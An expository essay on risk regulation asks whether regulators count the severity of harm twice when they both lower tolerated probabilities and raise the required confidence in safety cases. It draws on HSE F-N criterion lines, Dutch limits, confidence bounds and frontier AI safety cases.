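# Counting the severity of harm twice in AI risk limits and standards of evidence

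## What are the two adjustments for severity?

When an accident could be very bad, a regulator can lower the probability it is willing to tolerate, and it can ask for stronger evidence that the probability really is that low. Each adjustment makes sense on its own, but a regulator who makes both may be counting the same deaths twice, and may reject a system by a stricter standard than the danger warrants. The question arises in safety rules for chemical plants and nuclear reactors, and more recently for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models.

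### Severity, risk limits and F-N curves

Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened. Regulators usually measure it in deaths, but sometimes in injuries or money. Severity does not depend on likelihood, so a meteorite hitting a city counts as extremely severe even though it is extremely unlikely. A risk limit is the highest probability, or the highest yearly frequency, that a rule allows for a harm of a given severity. For rare events, yearly probability and frequency are nearly equal. An accident that happens on average once in 5,000 years has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening in any one year.

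Some limits cap the risk to each individual and stay the same whether ten people live next to a plant or ten thousand. In 2001 Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published such limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*: a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for a worker, and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them. Engineers account for scale with a second measure, societal risk, which grows with the number of people an accident would affect. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) compares two equally likely accidents, one affecting a single person and the other 100. The second has 100 times the societal risk.

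The standard way to show societal risk is the F-N curve, a graph of the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. For example, a plant might have only two possible serious accidents: a fire that would kill 60 people, expected once in 10,000 years, and a toxic release that would kill 600, expected once in 100,000 years. Both would kill at least 50 people, so the curve's value at N = 50 is the sum of the two frequencies, 11 in 100,000 per year. At N = 500 only the toxic release counts, so the value is 1 in 100,000. A regulator can draw a limit on the same graph and check whether the plant's curve stays below it.

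The starting point for HSE's limit is an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site, which HSE proposes to treat as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This point came from a political decision. HSE based it on the risk that British society had been prepared to tolerate from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers judged just tolerable after improvements and discussion in Parliament. HSE says the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums, and it describes its figures as guidelines, not rigid benchmarks.

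One point does not tell anyone what to tolerate for 500 deaths. In a note to its own inspectors, *HID's Approach to 'As Low As Reasonably Practicable' (ALARP) Decisions*, HSE supplied the rest by drawing a line of slope -1 through the anchor. An F-N graph normally has logarithmic axes, on which each equal step multiplies the number by ten, so a slope of -1 means that ten times the deaths brings a tenth of the tolerated frequency. As a formula:

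F(N) = (1/5,000) × (50/N) = 0.01/N

The limit is therefore 1 in 50,000 a year for 500 or more deaths and 1 in 500,000 a year for 5,000 or more. At each of these points, the number of deaths multiplied by the frequency is 0.01 a year, or an average of one death per century.

The line has a weaker official standing than the point. HSE withdrew the inspectors' note and then its replacement, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, but HSE still lists the 2001 document in its *Expert guidance on risk management*. The line is nonetheless a convenient yardstick because its arithmetic is simple and its treatment of severity is explicit.

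### Claims, confidence and doubt

HSE's criterion depends on an estimated frequency. Serious accidents are too rare for analysts to measure their frequency directly, so they estimate it from component failure rates, models and judgement. HSE's note to inspectors accepted that these estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Suppose an analyst estimates the frequency of a 50-death accident at 1 in 20,000 a year. That is a quarter of the limit, so the plant passes. If the estimate was too optimistic by a factor of ten, the true frequency is 1 in 2,000, and the plant has passed despite being at two and a half times the limit.

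Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, separate uncertainty in the world from uncertainty in the assessment. They were writing about software, where the first kind is not knowing when the program will meet the inputs that make it fail. The second kind is not knowing whether the assessment is sound, because its assumptions may be false, its reasoning flawed or its evidence thin. More evidence can raise confidence in an assessment, but they think it will rarely remove all doubt.

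For example, the claim "this die lands on six one time in six" is about the die, and it states a probability. Confidence is a separate probability, the probability that the claim is true, and here it depends on how sure the speaker is that nobody has loaded the die. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method for assessing arguments about safety, defines doubt as one minus confidence, so someone who is 90% confident that the die is fair has 10% doubt. Confidence in this sense is a person's degree of belief, based on evidence, and two people looking at the same die can reasonably have different levels of it.

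Suppose a company wants to release a language model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Defenders could use it to repair their systems, but an attacker could use it to shut down a hospital's computers, and patients could die. The regulator sets a limit of 1 in 1,000 for the probability that, in the year after release, the model enables an attack that kills ten or more people. (HSE's line for ten deaths would be the same, though HSE never meant it for software.) The company then has to support the claim that the probability of this harm is below 1 in 1,000.

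The company supports this claim in a document called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to stand up to challenge, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and other safety-critical industries followed. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute set out a research agenda on them in 2024. In the hospital example, the safety case might contain tests of what the model can do, a description of the safeguards against misuse, and an argument connecting both to the figure of one in a thousand. A reader who finishes it 95% sure that the claim is true has 5% doubt.

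### The two adjustments side by side

Suppose the company has a second model that could help an attacker disable a city's water supply and kill a thousand people. The regulator can be stricter with this model in two ways. It can lower the limit, so that the company must support a more demanding claim. Or it can raise the required confidence (also called the evidentiary bar), which is how sure the regulator must be of the claim before it approves the release. A regulator that made both adjustments might have a schedule like this one, in which the limits follow HSE's line and the confidence figures are made up for illustration.

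| Deaths in the attack | Tolerated probability in a year | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 95% |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% |

Reading down the table, the tolerated probability falls with severity and the required confidence rises with it.

Both adjustments have advocates in AI safety. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) favours limits with a larger safety margin for more severe harms. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) holds that more safety-critical systems must meet a higher standard of confidence. Neither adjustment is routine yet. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that AI developers mostly act on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, and seldom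 write down the likelihood they would tolerate for a given harm.

The two adjustments also appear together in other areas of engineering. Many industries sort safety functions into "safety integrity levels", and functions at higher levels must fail more rarely. Bloomfield and colleagues observed that people also seem to expect more confidence at higher levels, although each level is, on its face, only a range of failure probabilities.

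### The charge of double counting and the first reply

The worst attacks in the top and bottom rows of the table differ a hundredfold in deaths, and the tolerated probability is a hundred times lower for the model with the deadlier attack. At these limits, both models would cause an average of one death per century. But the regulator also tolerates fifty times less doubt about that model, 0.1% rather than 5%. A critic can fairly ask what justifies this stricter standard. If the reason is that a thousand people could die, the regulator is counting that fact twice, because the lower limit already accounts for it.

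Double counting means tightening a second standard because a harm is severe, when the first standard has already taken full account of that severity and no separate reason supports tightening the second. Making two adjustments is therefore not an error in itself. A defender can answer the charge of double counting by arguing that the risk limit did not take full account of the severity of a thousand deaths, or by giving a separate reason for the higher standard of evidence.

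The charge matters in practice because refusing a model can also do harm. The second model might be well below its limit, with a safety case that makes the regulator 99% sure of this. It would still fail under the table, although 99% would have been more than enough for the first model. People whose water supply the model could have helped to secure would then lose that protection because the regulator was 99% sure instead of 99.9%.

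Defenders of the two standards can first reply that the limit concerns the risk itself, while the required confidence concerns how far anyone can trust the estimate of that risk. Either can change without the other. If the company spends another month testing its model and changes nothing, the model is as dangerous as before, but confidence in the claim may have increased considerably. If it adds a safeguard that nobody has tested, the danger may have fallen with no gain in confidence. British nuclear regulation offers a rough precedent for treating the two separately. Much of it rests on the principle that a failure rate should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Bloomfield and colleagues report that a study group on computers in the nuclear industry, which included two of them, recommended a companion principle that one should be as confident as reasonably practicable (ACARP) in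 the truth of the claim. As of 2007, nobody had yet adopted the recommendation.

The reply is right that risk and confidence are different quantities, but that doesn't mean severity enters each of them independently, because doubt about an estimate is part of the probability of harm. In the die example, suppose the 10% doubt is the chance that the die is rigged to always land on six. The chance of a six on the next throw is then 90% of one in six, plus 10% of certainty, which makes 25%. Anyone betting on the throw should use this figure, and it already includes the doubt.

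The same sum works for the hospital example. Say the regulator is 95% confident in the company's claim. If the claim is true, the probability of a deadly attack is 1 in 2,000, which is well inside the limit of 1 in 1,000. If it is false, because the tests missed something, the probability is 1 in 50. The overall probability of harm is then 0.95 × 1/2,000 + 0.05 × 1/50, or about 1 in 680. That is over the limit, and about two-thirds of it comes from the 5% chance that the claim is wrong. At 99% confidence, the overall probability falls to about 1 in 1,400, which passes. The regulator found that 95% confidence was too low and 99% was enough by comparing the overall probability with the limit, without setting an evidentiary bar. These results depend on the assumed figure of 1 in 50. A low enough figure would have let the model through at 95%, and a high enough one would have kept it out even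 at 99%. In the worst case, as Bloomfield and colleagues show, doubt adds almost in full to the claimed probability of failure.

This is a problem for the first reply. If a limit can already require a certain level of confidence, then a limit that falls with severity may already require more confidence for worse harms, and a separate standard of evidence that rises with severity could repeat that requirement. But regulators often have no overall probability to work with. HSE's criterion refers to an estimated frequency and attaches no level of confidence to it, so a confident estimate of 1 in 20,000 is treated the same as a shaky one. Whether the higher standard of evidence repeats the lower limit or fills a gap in it depends, at least in part, on whether the regulator compares the limit with an overall probability or an estimated frequency.

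## How much weight does a risk limit already give to severity?

A regulator can count severity twice only if the risk limit already accounts for it. The weight the limit gives to severity depends mainly on the slope of the line.

### Slopes and aversion to large accidents

On HSE's line, which has a slope of -1, a plant at the limit kills an average of 0.01 people a year, whether its only possible accident would kill 10 people or 1,000. Engineers call such a line risk neutral because each death counts the same, however many others die in the accident. For accidents of a single size, the line counts severity once, in exact proportion to the number of deaths.

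Steeper lines count severity more heavily. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook from the Dutch technical university, gives the line that the Netherlands uses for hazardous industrial sites:

F(N) = 0.001/N²

The slope is -2, so ten times the deaths brings a hundredth of the tolerated frequency.

| Deaths in the accident | HSE's line (slope -1), per year | Dutch line (slope -2), per year |
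|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The Dutch line is 100 times stricter than HSE's at ten deaths and 10,000 times stricter at a thousand. Dutch authorities may still accept a site above the line if they give reasons, and they must also give reasons for accepting a site below it.

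A rule that penalises unpredictability can produce the square in the Dutch formula. A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed this limit on the yearly deaths that an activity causes across the whole country:

E(N) + 3σ(N) ≤ 100β

Here E(N) is the expected number of deaths, σ(N) is the standard deviation (how far a year's toll typically is from the average), and β is a policy factor that is smaller for risks people do not choose. If an accident kills N people and has a small yearly probability p, the expected number of deaths is Np and the standard deviation is about N√p. For an accident that kills 1,000 people with a probability of one in a million, these are 0.001 and 1, so the standard deviation dominates. The rule is then effectively a cap on N√p, so the highest allowed p is proportional to 1/N². TU Delft shows that with β at 0.03 and 1,000 similar sites in the country, the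 rule gives each site a limit of 0.001/N², which is the Dutch industrial line.

The usual argument for a steep line is that the public minds one large disaster more than many small accidents with the same total deaths. The regulator, HSE, observed in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) that people view a danger differently if they cannot judge it from experience, particularly dread it, or could not escape its consequences. A further reason, given in HSE's withdrawn note to inspectors, is that a disaster can destroy public trust in the company, the regulator and the government, even if the existing precautions were very good. After the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, for example, there was a public inquiry, and HSE faced major costs and staffing changes.

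The trust argument seems stronger than the argument from dread, because it identifies further harm that an accident would do. But a steep slope is a crude way to allow for that harm. In *F-N Criterion lines*, the engineering consultant Niels Peter Høj works out the implications in money, starting from a value of 7 million Swiss francs for preventing one death. With a slope of -2, each death in an accident that kills 100 people counts 100 times as much, or 700 million francs. An accident that kills 1,000 people counts as a loss of 7 trillion francs, though the deaths at their ordinary value would come to only 7 billion. With a slope of -3, the loss is 7,000 trillion francs, more than 70 times the world's yearly output.

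Høj recommends estimating the indirect consequences of large accidents and including them explicitly. If an explosion would kill 100 people and the evacuation another 20, the regulator can enter 120 deaths on the graph and keep the slope at -1. Anyone reading the decision can then see what the extra strictness is for. If the regulator uses a steep line instead, people can easily forget why, and somebody may later cite public trust again to demand stronger evidence.

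The case for making both the risk limit and the standard of evidence stricter as severity rises therefore depends on the limit's slope. If the slope is -1, a defender can argue that a disaster does more harm than its death toll measures and that the limit doesn't account for this. A regulator who sets a slope of -2 has already allowed for that extra harm, probably generously.

### Why the same line can allow different amounts of harm

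The proportional counting on HSE's line breaks down when a system can have accidents of several sizes. On an F-N graph, the expected number of deaths per year is the sum of the curve's heights at N = 1, 2, 3 and so on. An accident that kills three people appears in the curve at 1, at 2 and at 3, so it contributes three times, as it should. If the only possible accident is at its limit on a line of 0.01/N, the sum is 0.01 whatever the accident's size. But suppose that accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths are possible, and that the curve touches the line at every N. The sum is then

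0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.075

Høj reports this figure for a curve of this kind. Both systems are exactly at the limit, and one kills 7.5 times as many people as the other.

This happens because a system passes or fails at a single point, where its curve is highest relative to the line. A plant whose only possible accident would kill 100 people, at a frequency of 1.1 in 10,000 a year, would fail with 0.011 expected deaths a year. The system in Høj's example would pass with nearly seven times as many expected deaths. *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) makes this objection and a more serious one, that the verdicts are inconsistent.

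In *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, Evans and Høj (2023) use a simple limit of 1/N accidents a year with N or more deaths. One system has an accident that kills 10 people and happens 0.1 times a year. Another has an accident that kills 100 people and happens 0.01 times a year. Each is exactly at its limit. If a regulator assesses the two as one system, consistency requires a combined limit of 2/N, and the combined system should be exactly at that limit too. But its frequency of accidents with 10 or more deaths is 0.11 a year, against a limit of 0.2, and its frequency of accidents with 100 or more deaths is 0.01, against a limit of 0.02. The combined system therefore reaches at most 55% of its limit, although neither part has changed. If the regulator kept the limit at 1/N, the combined system would fail, because 0.11 is more than 0.1.

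Regulators therefore have to decide what counts as one system. HSE treats everything one company controls at one location as a single activity, and does the same for a whole pipeline or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. Its withdrawn note to inspectors set the intolerable level ten times higher where several sites contributed to the risk in one area. The type of graph also affects the results, as *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*, a paper in *Hydropower & Dams*, illustrates with two examples. The paper reports that most dam-safety authorities that explicitly consider risk use F-N charts, while the US Bureau of Reclamation uses f-N charts, which do not add in the frequencies of larger accidents.

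These faults give some support to the defender of two standards, since a system can meet a limit line that doesn't count all the deaths the system would cause. But requiring stronger evidence is the wrong remedy. Being 99.9% sure that Høj's system touches the line and never crosses it does not reduce the 0.075 deaths a year. Evans and Verlander instead propose minimising expected disutility, which means the average harm from accidents of all sizes. A regulator who thinks that large accidents are disproportionately bad can openly give them more weight in that average, so that severity is counted only once.

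### Where else HSE takes severity into account

Under British safety policy, an operator whose risk is below the limit still has to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. Since a 1949 court case, Edwards v. National Coal Board, this has meant taking any available precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's guidance gives rough numbers for this test. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million. In its notes to inspectors, it multiplied the benefit by a factor of at least 1, and possibly 2, for risks so low that they are almost broadly acceptable, and by at least 10 for risks at the edge of what is intolerable. HSE says in its principles for cost-benefit analysis that the factor should rise with the risk to individuals and with the extent and severity of major accidents.

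Suppose an accident would kill 100 people and has a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, the limit on HSE's line. A blast wall would halve the frequency, saving an average of 0.005 lives a year, or 0.1 lives over 20 years, worth £100,000. With a factor of 10, the operator has to build the wall unless it costs more than £1 million. If the accident would kill only ten people, at the same frequency, the wall would save a tenth as many lives, worth £10,000. This accident is also at only a tenth of its limit, so an inspector might settle on a factor of 3, and the operator would have to spend up to £30,000. The first accident would kill ten times as many people, but the operator could have to spend over 30 times as much to halve its frequency.

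This is a fairly clear case of counting severity twice. More deaths raise the benefit in proportion, and they also raise the factor, because a deadlier accident has a lower limit and so is closer to it. HSE has a separate reason for using a factor above 1, which is to err on the side of safety when estimates are uncertain. That reason would justify a factor that rises with the number of deaths only if estimates were less reliable for deadlier accidents.

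In the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, a British government taskforce proposed replacing the gross disproportion test. The review found the case law inconsistent and cited a Supreme Court judge who had called the phrase an unjustified gloss on the statute. The new test would ask whether a precaution is proportionate, given the likelihood of the harm, the number of people it could affect, the cost, and whether the precaution would prevent a desirable activity. According to *Unlocking the future* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the Prime Minister accepted all the recommendations in principle and promised to implement them within two years. The new test would still count severity twice if inspectors kept multiplying the benefit by a factor that rises with the death toll.

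In its 2001 document, HSE also gives extra weight to hazards that cause what it calls societal concern. These include hazards that could affect future generations or cause severe harm, such as a major explosion in a built-up area. Whether this counts severity twice depends on the reason for the concern. An F-N graph counts all deaths alike, so giving a site extra weight because it is next to a school, or a chemical extra weight because it could harm people not yet born, adds something the graph leaves out. But extra weight for an explosion merely because it would kill many people counts those deaths twice, since the limit is already stricter for accidents that kill more people.

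HSE's safety factors for toxic substances work differently. Assessors find the highest exposure at which studies have observed no harmful effect, then set the workplace limit lower. If that exposure is 50 milligrams per cubic metre of air, a safety factor of 10 gives a limit of 5. The size of the factor depends on the quality of the data, whether the data come from animals, and how severe the effect would be. HSE therefore combines severity and weak evidence in a single number. This resembles the practice the critic objects to, but severity is counted only once if it enters only through the safety factor. These exposure limits do not normally state a probability of harm, and no F-N line has been applied to the same effect beforehand.

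The precautionary principle, as HSE applies it, also avoids counting severity twice in most cases. HSE invokes the principle when there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the likelihood is remote, and the science is too uncertain for anyone to assess the consequences and likelihood confidently enough for an ordinary risk assessment. HSE then works from credible scenarios, up to the worst case possible. It may assume, for instance, that a chemical suspected of causing cancer does cause it. When the likelihood is highly uncertain, assessors assume that the event will happen and consider only its consequences. This gives severity great weight, but in cases where there is no usable frequency to compare with a limit, so severity has not already been counted through the limit.

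In a later note to inspectors, HSE used a looser test. It expected operators to adopt any measure that seemed reasonable at first sight if the uncertainty was large *or* the worst case would put many people at risk. With "or" in place of "and", a large possible death toll was enough to call for extra precaution, even when the frequency was well known and the limit already allowed for the deaths.

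### Extinction and the far end of the line

Nothing in the formula for HSE's line stops anyone from extending it to the death of everyone alive. For 8 billion deaths it gives

0.01 / 8,000,000,000 = 1.25 × 10⁻¹²

or 1.25 in a trillion a year. That is once in 800 billion years, nearly 60 times the age of the universe.

HSE has good reason not to extend its criterion this far. It calls a risk tolerable when society is willing to live with it in return for certain benefits, and it based its figure on what ministers accepted at one group of industrial sites. The figure therefore reflects the benefits of those sites and the cost of making them safer, as well as the number of people they could kill. HSE uses stricter criteria when it advises on new housing near a chemical plant, because refusing permission for new homes costs much less than altering an existing plant and neighbourhood. Dams, stadiums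 and technologies that could end human life have different benefits and different costs of prevention from those industrial sites.

Physicists have faced a version of this problem. Around 2000, some people worried that a new particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States might create a hypothetical form of matter that would consume the Earth. A group of physicists calculated that the probability was below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life and called this a safe bound. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, replied that with 6 billion people alive, the bound allowed for up to 120 expected deaths. HSE's line would allow 0.1 expected deaths over the same ten years. Kent stressed that the figure was only an upper bound, so the real risk could have been far smaller. The physicists also had theoretical arguments that the disaster could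 not happen.

Kent himself used policy on radiation hazards as the comparison. He argued that, to be consistent with that policy, the probability of a global catastrophe should be no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, over a thousand times stricter than HSE's line. This figure includes no aversion to large disasters and gives no value to future generations, and Kent thought that including them could justify a limit many orders of magnitude lower. The limit that treats extinction proportionally therefore depends on which existing policy one starts from and on whether severity includes people who would never be born. Anyone who thinks the loss of those people matters will think that a limit that leaves them out does not take full account of severity.

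Showing that a system meets the limit also becomes very hard at such low frequencies. HSE accepted that estimates for ordinary industrial accidents could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and no operating record could show directly that something happens less than once in 800 billion years. To avoid requiring the impossible, a regulator can stop lowering the line at some minimum frequency. TU Delft includes such cut-offs, in frequency or in the number of deaths, among the features that define a limit line.

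The two kinds of cut-off have opposite effects on the weight of severity. A maximum number of deaths, beyond which the regulator allows no risk at all, gives severity unlimited weight. HSE's nuclear document leaves room for this, saying that regulators may have to refuse a risk because the outcome is so unacceptable. A minimum frequency gives no weight to additional deaths once the limit reaches it. If a regulator ended HSE's line at one in a million a year, the limit would stop falling at 10,000 deaths. An accident that would kill a million people could then be just within the limit with an average of one death a year, 100 times what the line allows elsewhere. A regulator who asked for stronger evidence about that accident because of the 990,000 deaths above 10,000 would not be counting them twice, since they had not affected the limit.

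## Does a limit on risk already set how confident we must be?

When the regulator in the hospital example compared the limit with the overall probability of harm, 95% confidence was too low and 99% was enough. How much confidence a limit requires, and whether it requires more for worse harms, depends on how dangerous the system could be if the safety case is wrong.

### The worst that doubt can do

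Bloomfield and colleagues worked out the required confidence for the most cautious case, in which a false claim could mean anything up to certain failure. They wrote about systems that have to work when called on, such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor, and measured safety as the probability that the system fails when needed. Suppose an expert says that this probability is at most y, with doubt x, but doesn't say how far above y it could be if the claim is false.

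To find the highest overall probability that fits this statement, assume the worst on both sides. The claim has a probability of 1 − x of being true, and in that case the probability of failure is at most y, so count it as y. If the claim is false, count failure as certain. The overall probability of failure is then at most

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

When x and y are both small, xy is negligible, so the bound is roughly the doubt plus the claimed probability. With 5% doubt about a claim of 1 in 1,000, the bound is about 5.1%, or about 1 in 20. Nearly all of it comes from the doubt.

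Suppose the overall probability of failure must be no higher than 1 in 1,000. An expert could meet this target by being certain of a claim of 1 in 1,000, or by being 99.9% confident that the system can never fail. Engineers usually take a middle course, collecting enough evidence to support a stronger claim, say 1 in 10,000, and then relying only on the weaker figure of 1 in 1,000. Bloomfield and colleagues had seen this reasoning in real safety cases. Under their bound, the claim of 1 in 10,000 uses up 0.0001 of the permitted 0.001, which leaves 0.0009 for doubt, so the expert must be 99.91% confident in the stronger claim. Making the claim ten times stronger hardly helps, because the doubt must still be smaller than the target. For a target of 1 in 100,000, the expert would need more than 99.999% confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues thought it unlikely that real experts would express so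 much confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, a follow-up by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), begins with a common informal argument that the bound does not support. In this argument, an expert who is 99% confident that the probability of failure is below 1 in 100,000 can treat it as below 1 in 1,000. With 1% doubt, however, the bound is just over 1 in 100, ten times the figure the expert wanted to use.

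The same paper concedes that the bound is too conservative to be useful in practice when it rests only on an expert's initial beliefs, but it becomes more useful once the system has worked for a while. An expert who is 99% confident in a claim of 1 in 2,000 starts with a bound of about 1 in 95. After 50 demands without a failure, the bound drops to about 1 in 1,750, because a system that was very likely to fail would almost certainly have done so by then. However, somebody has to bear the risk of those first 50 demands. A regulator deciding whether to release the hospital model has no run of earlier releases to learn from, and one failure could be the disaster that the limit was meant to prevent.

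### When the argument itself might be wrong

The bound assumes that a false claim means certain failure, which is often far too pessimistic. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, leave that figure open. They point out that when a scientific report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, the figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe, A for the argument being sound, and P(X | A) for the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Then

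P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds one in a million to the overall probability, making it about a thousand times what the report calculated. If the report had put the probability at 10%, the same possibility of a flaw would have made almost no difference. Doubt about the argument therefore matters most when the calculated probability is very small, and a limit that falls with severity requires very small probabilities for the worst harms.

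Ord and colleagues cite retractions of biomedical papers as evidence that flaws are common enough to matter. Under one statistical model, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Ord and colleagues also consider the calculation for the Brookhaven collider, which took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed. That is far higher than the probability of disaster that the physicists calculated, so their figure is a good guide to the overall probability only if disaster would still be extremely unlikely even if the argument were flawed.

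These rates give some idea of how often arguments fail, but not of how dangerous the world is when one does. A collider can be safe even if a physicist makes a mistake in proving it safe. Ord and colleagues accept that P(X | not A) is the hardest term to estimate. They also answer the objection that doubt could just as well mean the risk is lower than reported. They reply that when the reported figure is close to zero, almost any other figure is higher. That is correct, but it shows only the direction of the correction. The size still depends on P(X | not A), which perhaps nobody knows.

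Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives an example from aviation, with made-up numbers. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident at most once in 10 million flights, but the other 10% turn out much worse and have one every 100 flights. A passenger who boards a new model, without knowing which kind it is, faces a risk of up to

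0.9 × 1/10,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/100 ≈ 1/1,000

Suppose the regulator lowers the limit a hundredfold, and manufacturers respond by showing that the good models have an accident at most once in a billion flights. If 10% of models are still as bad as before, the passenger's risk stays at about 1 in 1,000. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, make the same general point that, while a system is new, a stronger claim held with the same confidence does not reduce the worst-case risk. This is a good argument for raising the required confidence. A regulator who lowers the limit for a deadlier system, but applies it only to the claimed figure and accepts as much doubt as before, may get almost no extra safety.

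All these calculations use the same formula. With x for doubt, c for the claimed probability, and q for the probability of harm if the claim is false,

overall probability = (1 − x) × c + x × q

Setting q to 1 gives the bound from 2007. Ord and colleagues used a q of 1 in 1,000, and Strigini used 1 in 100. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) recommend a formula of this form in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* to account for both the chance of being wrong and how wrong one might be.

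### Estimates that could be wrong by any amount

In practice, an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two, ten or a hundred, and underestimating a risk affects the average more than overestimating it by the same factor. Suppose an analyst's estimate is 1 in 1,000, but the true figure could just as easily be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The average of the three is about 1 in 270, because a risk ten times higher than the estimate adds 0.009, while one ten times lower subtracts only 0.0009.

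Bloomfield and colleagues modelled this with a lognormal distribution, which looks like a bell curve when the probabilities are on a logarithmic scale. Its position depends on a number μ and its width on a number σ:

most likely value = e^(μ − σ²)

mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

The mean is therefore e^(1.5σ²) times the most likely value, or about 9 times when σ is 1.2 and about 76 times when σ is 1.7. The mean is the overall probability of harm, so an expert who becomes less certain without changing the most likely value must raise their estimate of the risk.

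Their worked example uses the safety integrity level that covers failure probabilities from 0.001 to 0.01. The expert considers 0.003 the most likely value, which is well inside this band. If the expert is fairly certain, the mean is 0.004. If the expert is less certain, and the distribution is therefore wider, the mean rises to 0.01, at the edge of the next worse band, although the expert is still 67% confident that the system belongs in the better band.

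HSE accepts that its estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten. This roughly matches a lognormal distribution with σ at 1.2, which gives a 95% chance that the true figure is within a factor of about ten of the median. The earlier plant had an estimated risk of 1 in 20,000 a year against a limit of 1 in 5,000. If that estimate is the most likely value, the mean is about 1 in 2,300, and the plant fails. If it is the median, meaning that the true figure is as likely to be above it as below, the mean is about 1 in 9,700, and the plant passes. A regulator who asks for a "best estimate" without defining it could therefore get either result from the same evidence. Some regulators use a percentile test instead of the mean, comparing a high percentile of the estimated risk with the limit.

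To see whether experts' beliefs are lopsided like this, Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 European specialists to judge a safety function. They judged it four times: after a 20-minute presentation, after individually asking for more information, after seeing the information everyone else had received, and after a group discussion. Three of them had serious doubts and gave the system a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that its failure rate was in the band from 0.001 to 0.01, or a better one, but the mean failure rate implied by their beliefs was 0.01, at the edge of the band. If the rates they were 90% confident in averaged 0.003, the rates covered by the remaining 10% must have averaged about 0.07.

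Twelve people's judgments of one system are weak evidence about experts in general, and the researchers used the result mainly to show that a lopsided distribution is plausible. But it also illustrates that a regulator who knows only the confidence level doesn't know the overall probability of harm, because that partly depends on how bad the system might be in the remaining cases. The wide lognormal distribution at 67% confidence had the same mean as these experts did at 90%.

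### When should required confidence rise with severity?

Suppose the limit is L and the developer claims that the probability of harm is half of that, L/2. The overall probability is within the limit if

(1 − x) × L/2 + x × q ≤ L

which is the same as

x ≤ L / (2q − L)

The answer therefore depends on how q, the probability of harm if the claim is false, compares with the limit.

If the true risk is at most m times the limit when a claim is false, then q is mL. L cancels out, and the doubt can be as high as 1/(2m − 1). A slightly lower doubt of 1/(2m) is always low enough. If m is 10, the regulator can accept 5% doubt both for an accident that kills ten people and for one that kills a thousand, because the limit for the deadlier accident is already a hundred times stricter, and the highest possible risk if the claim is false is also a hundred times lower.

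If a false claim could mean certain harm, q is 1 and the doubt must be no higher than about L/2. Each time the limit falls by a factor of ten, the doubt must also fall by a factor of ten. Between these extremes, a false claim could mean a fixed probability of harm, say 1 in 100, whatever the limit is. Here too the permitted doubt falls with the limit, but it starts from a much higher level. For attacks of different sizes, with limits from HSE's line, the required confidence is:

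| Deaths in the attack | Limit | If a false claim means 10 times the limit | If a false claim means 1 in 100 | If a false claim means certain harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 95% | 99.95% |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 99.5% | 99.995% |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 95% | 99.95% | 99.9995% |

The regulator's hypothetical schedule required 95%, 99% and 99.9% confidence for these three sizes of attack. If a false claim means a risk of ten times the limit, the schedule is too strict for the two larger attacks. If it means a risk of 1 in 100, the schedule is slightly too lenient for them, even though it requires more confidence for more severe attacks.

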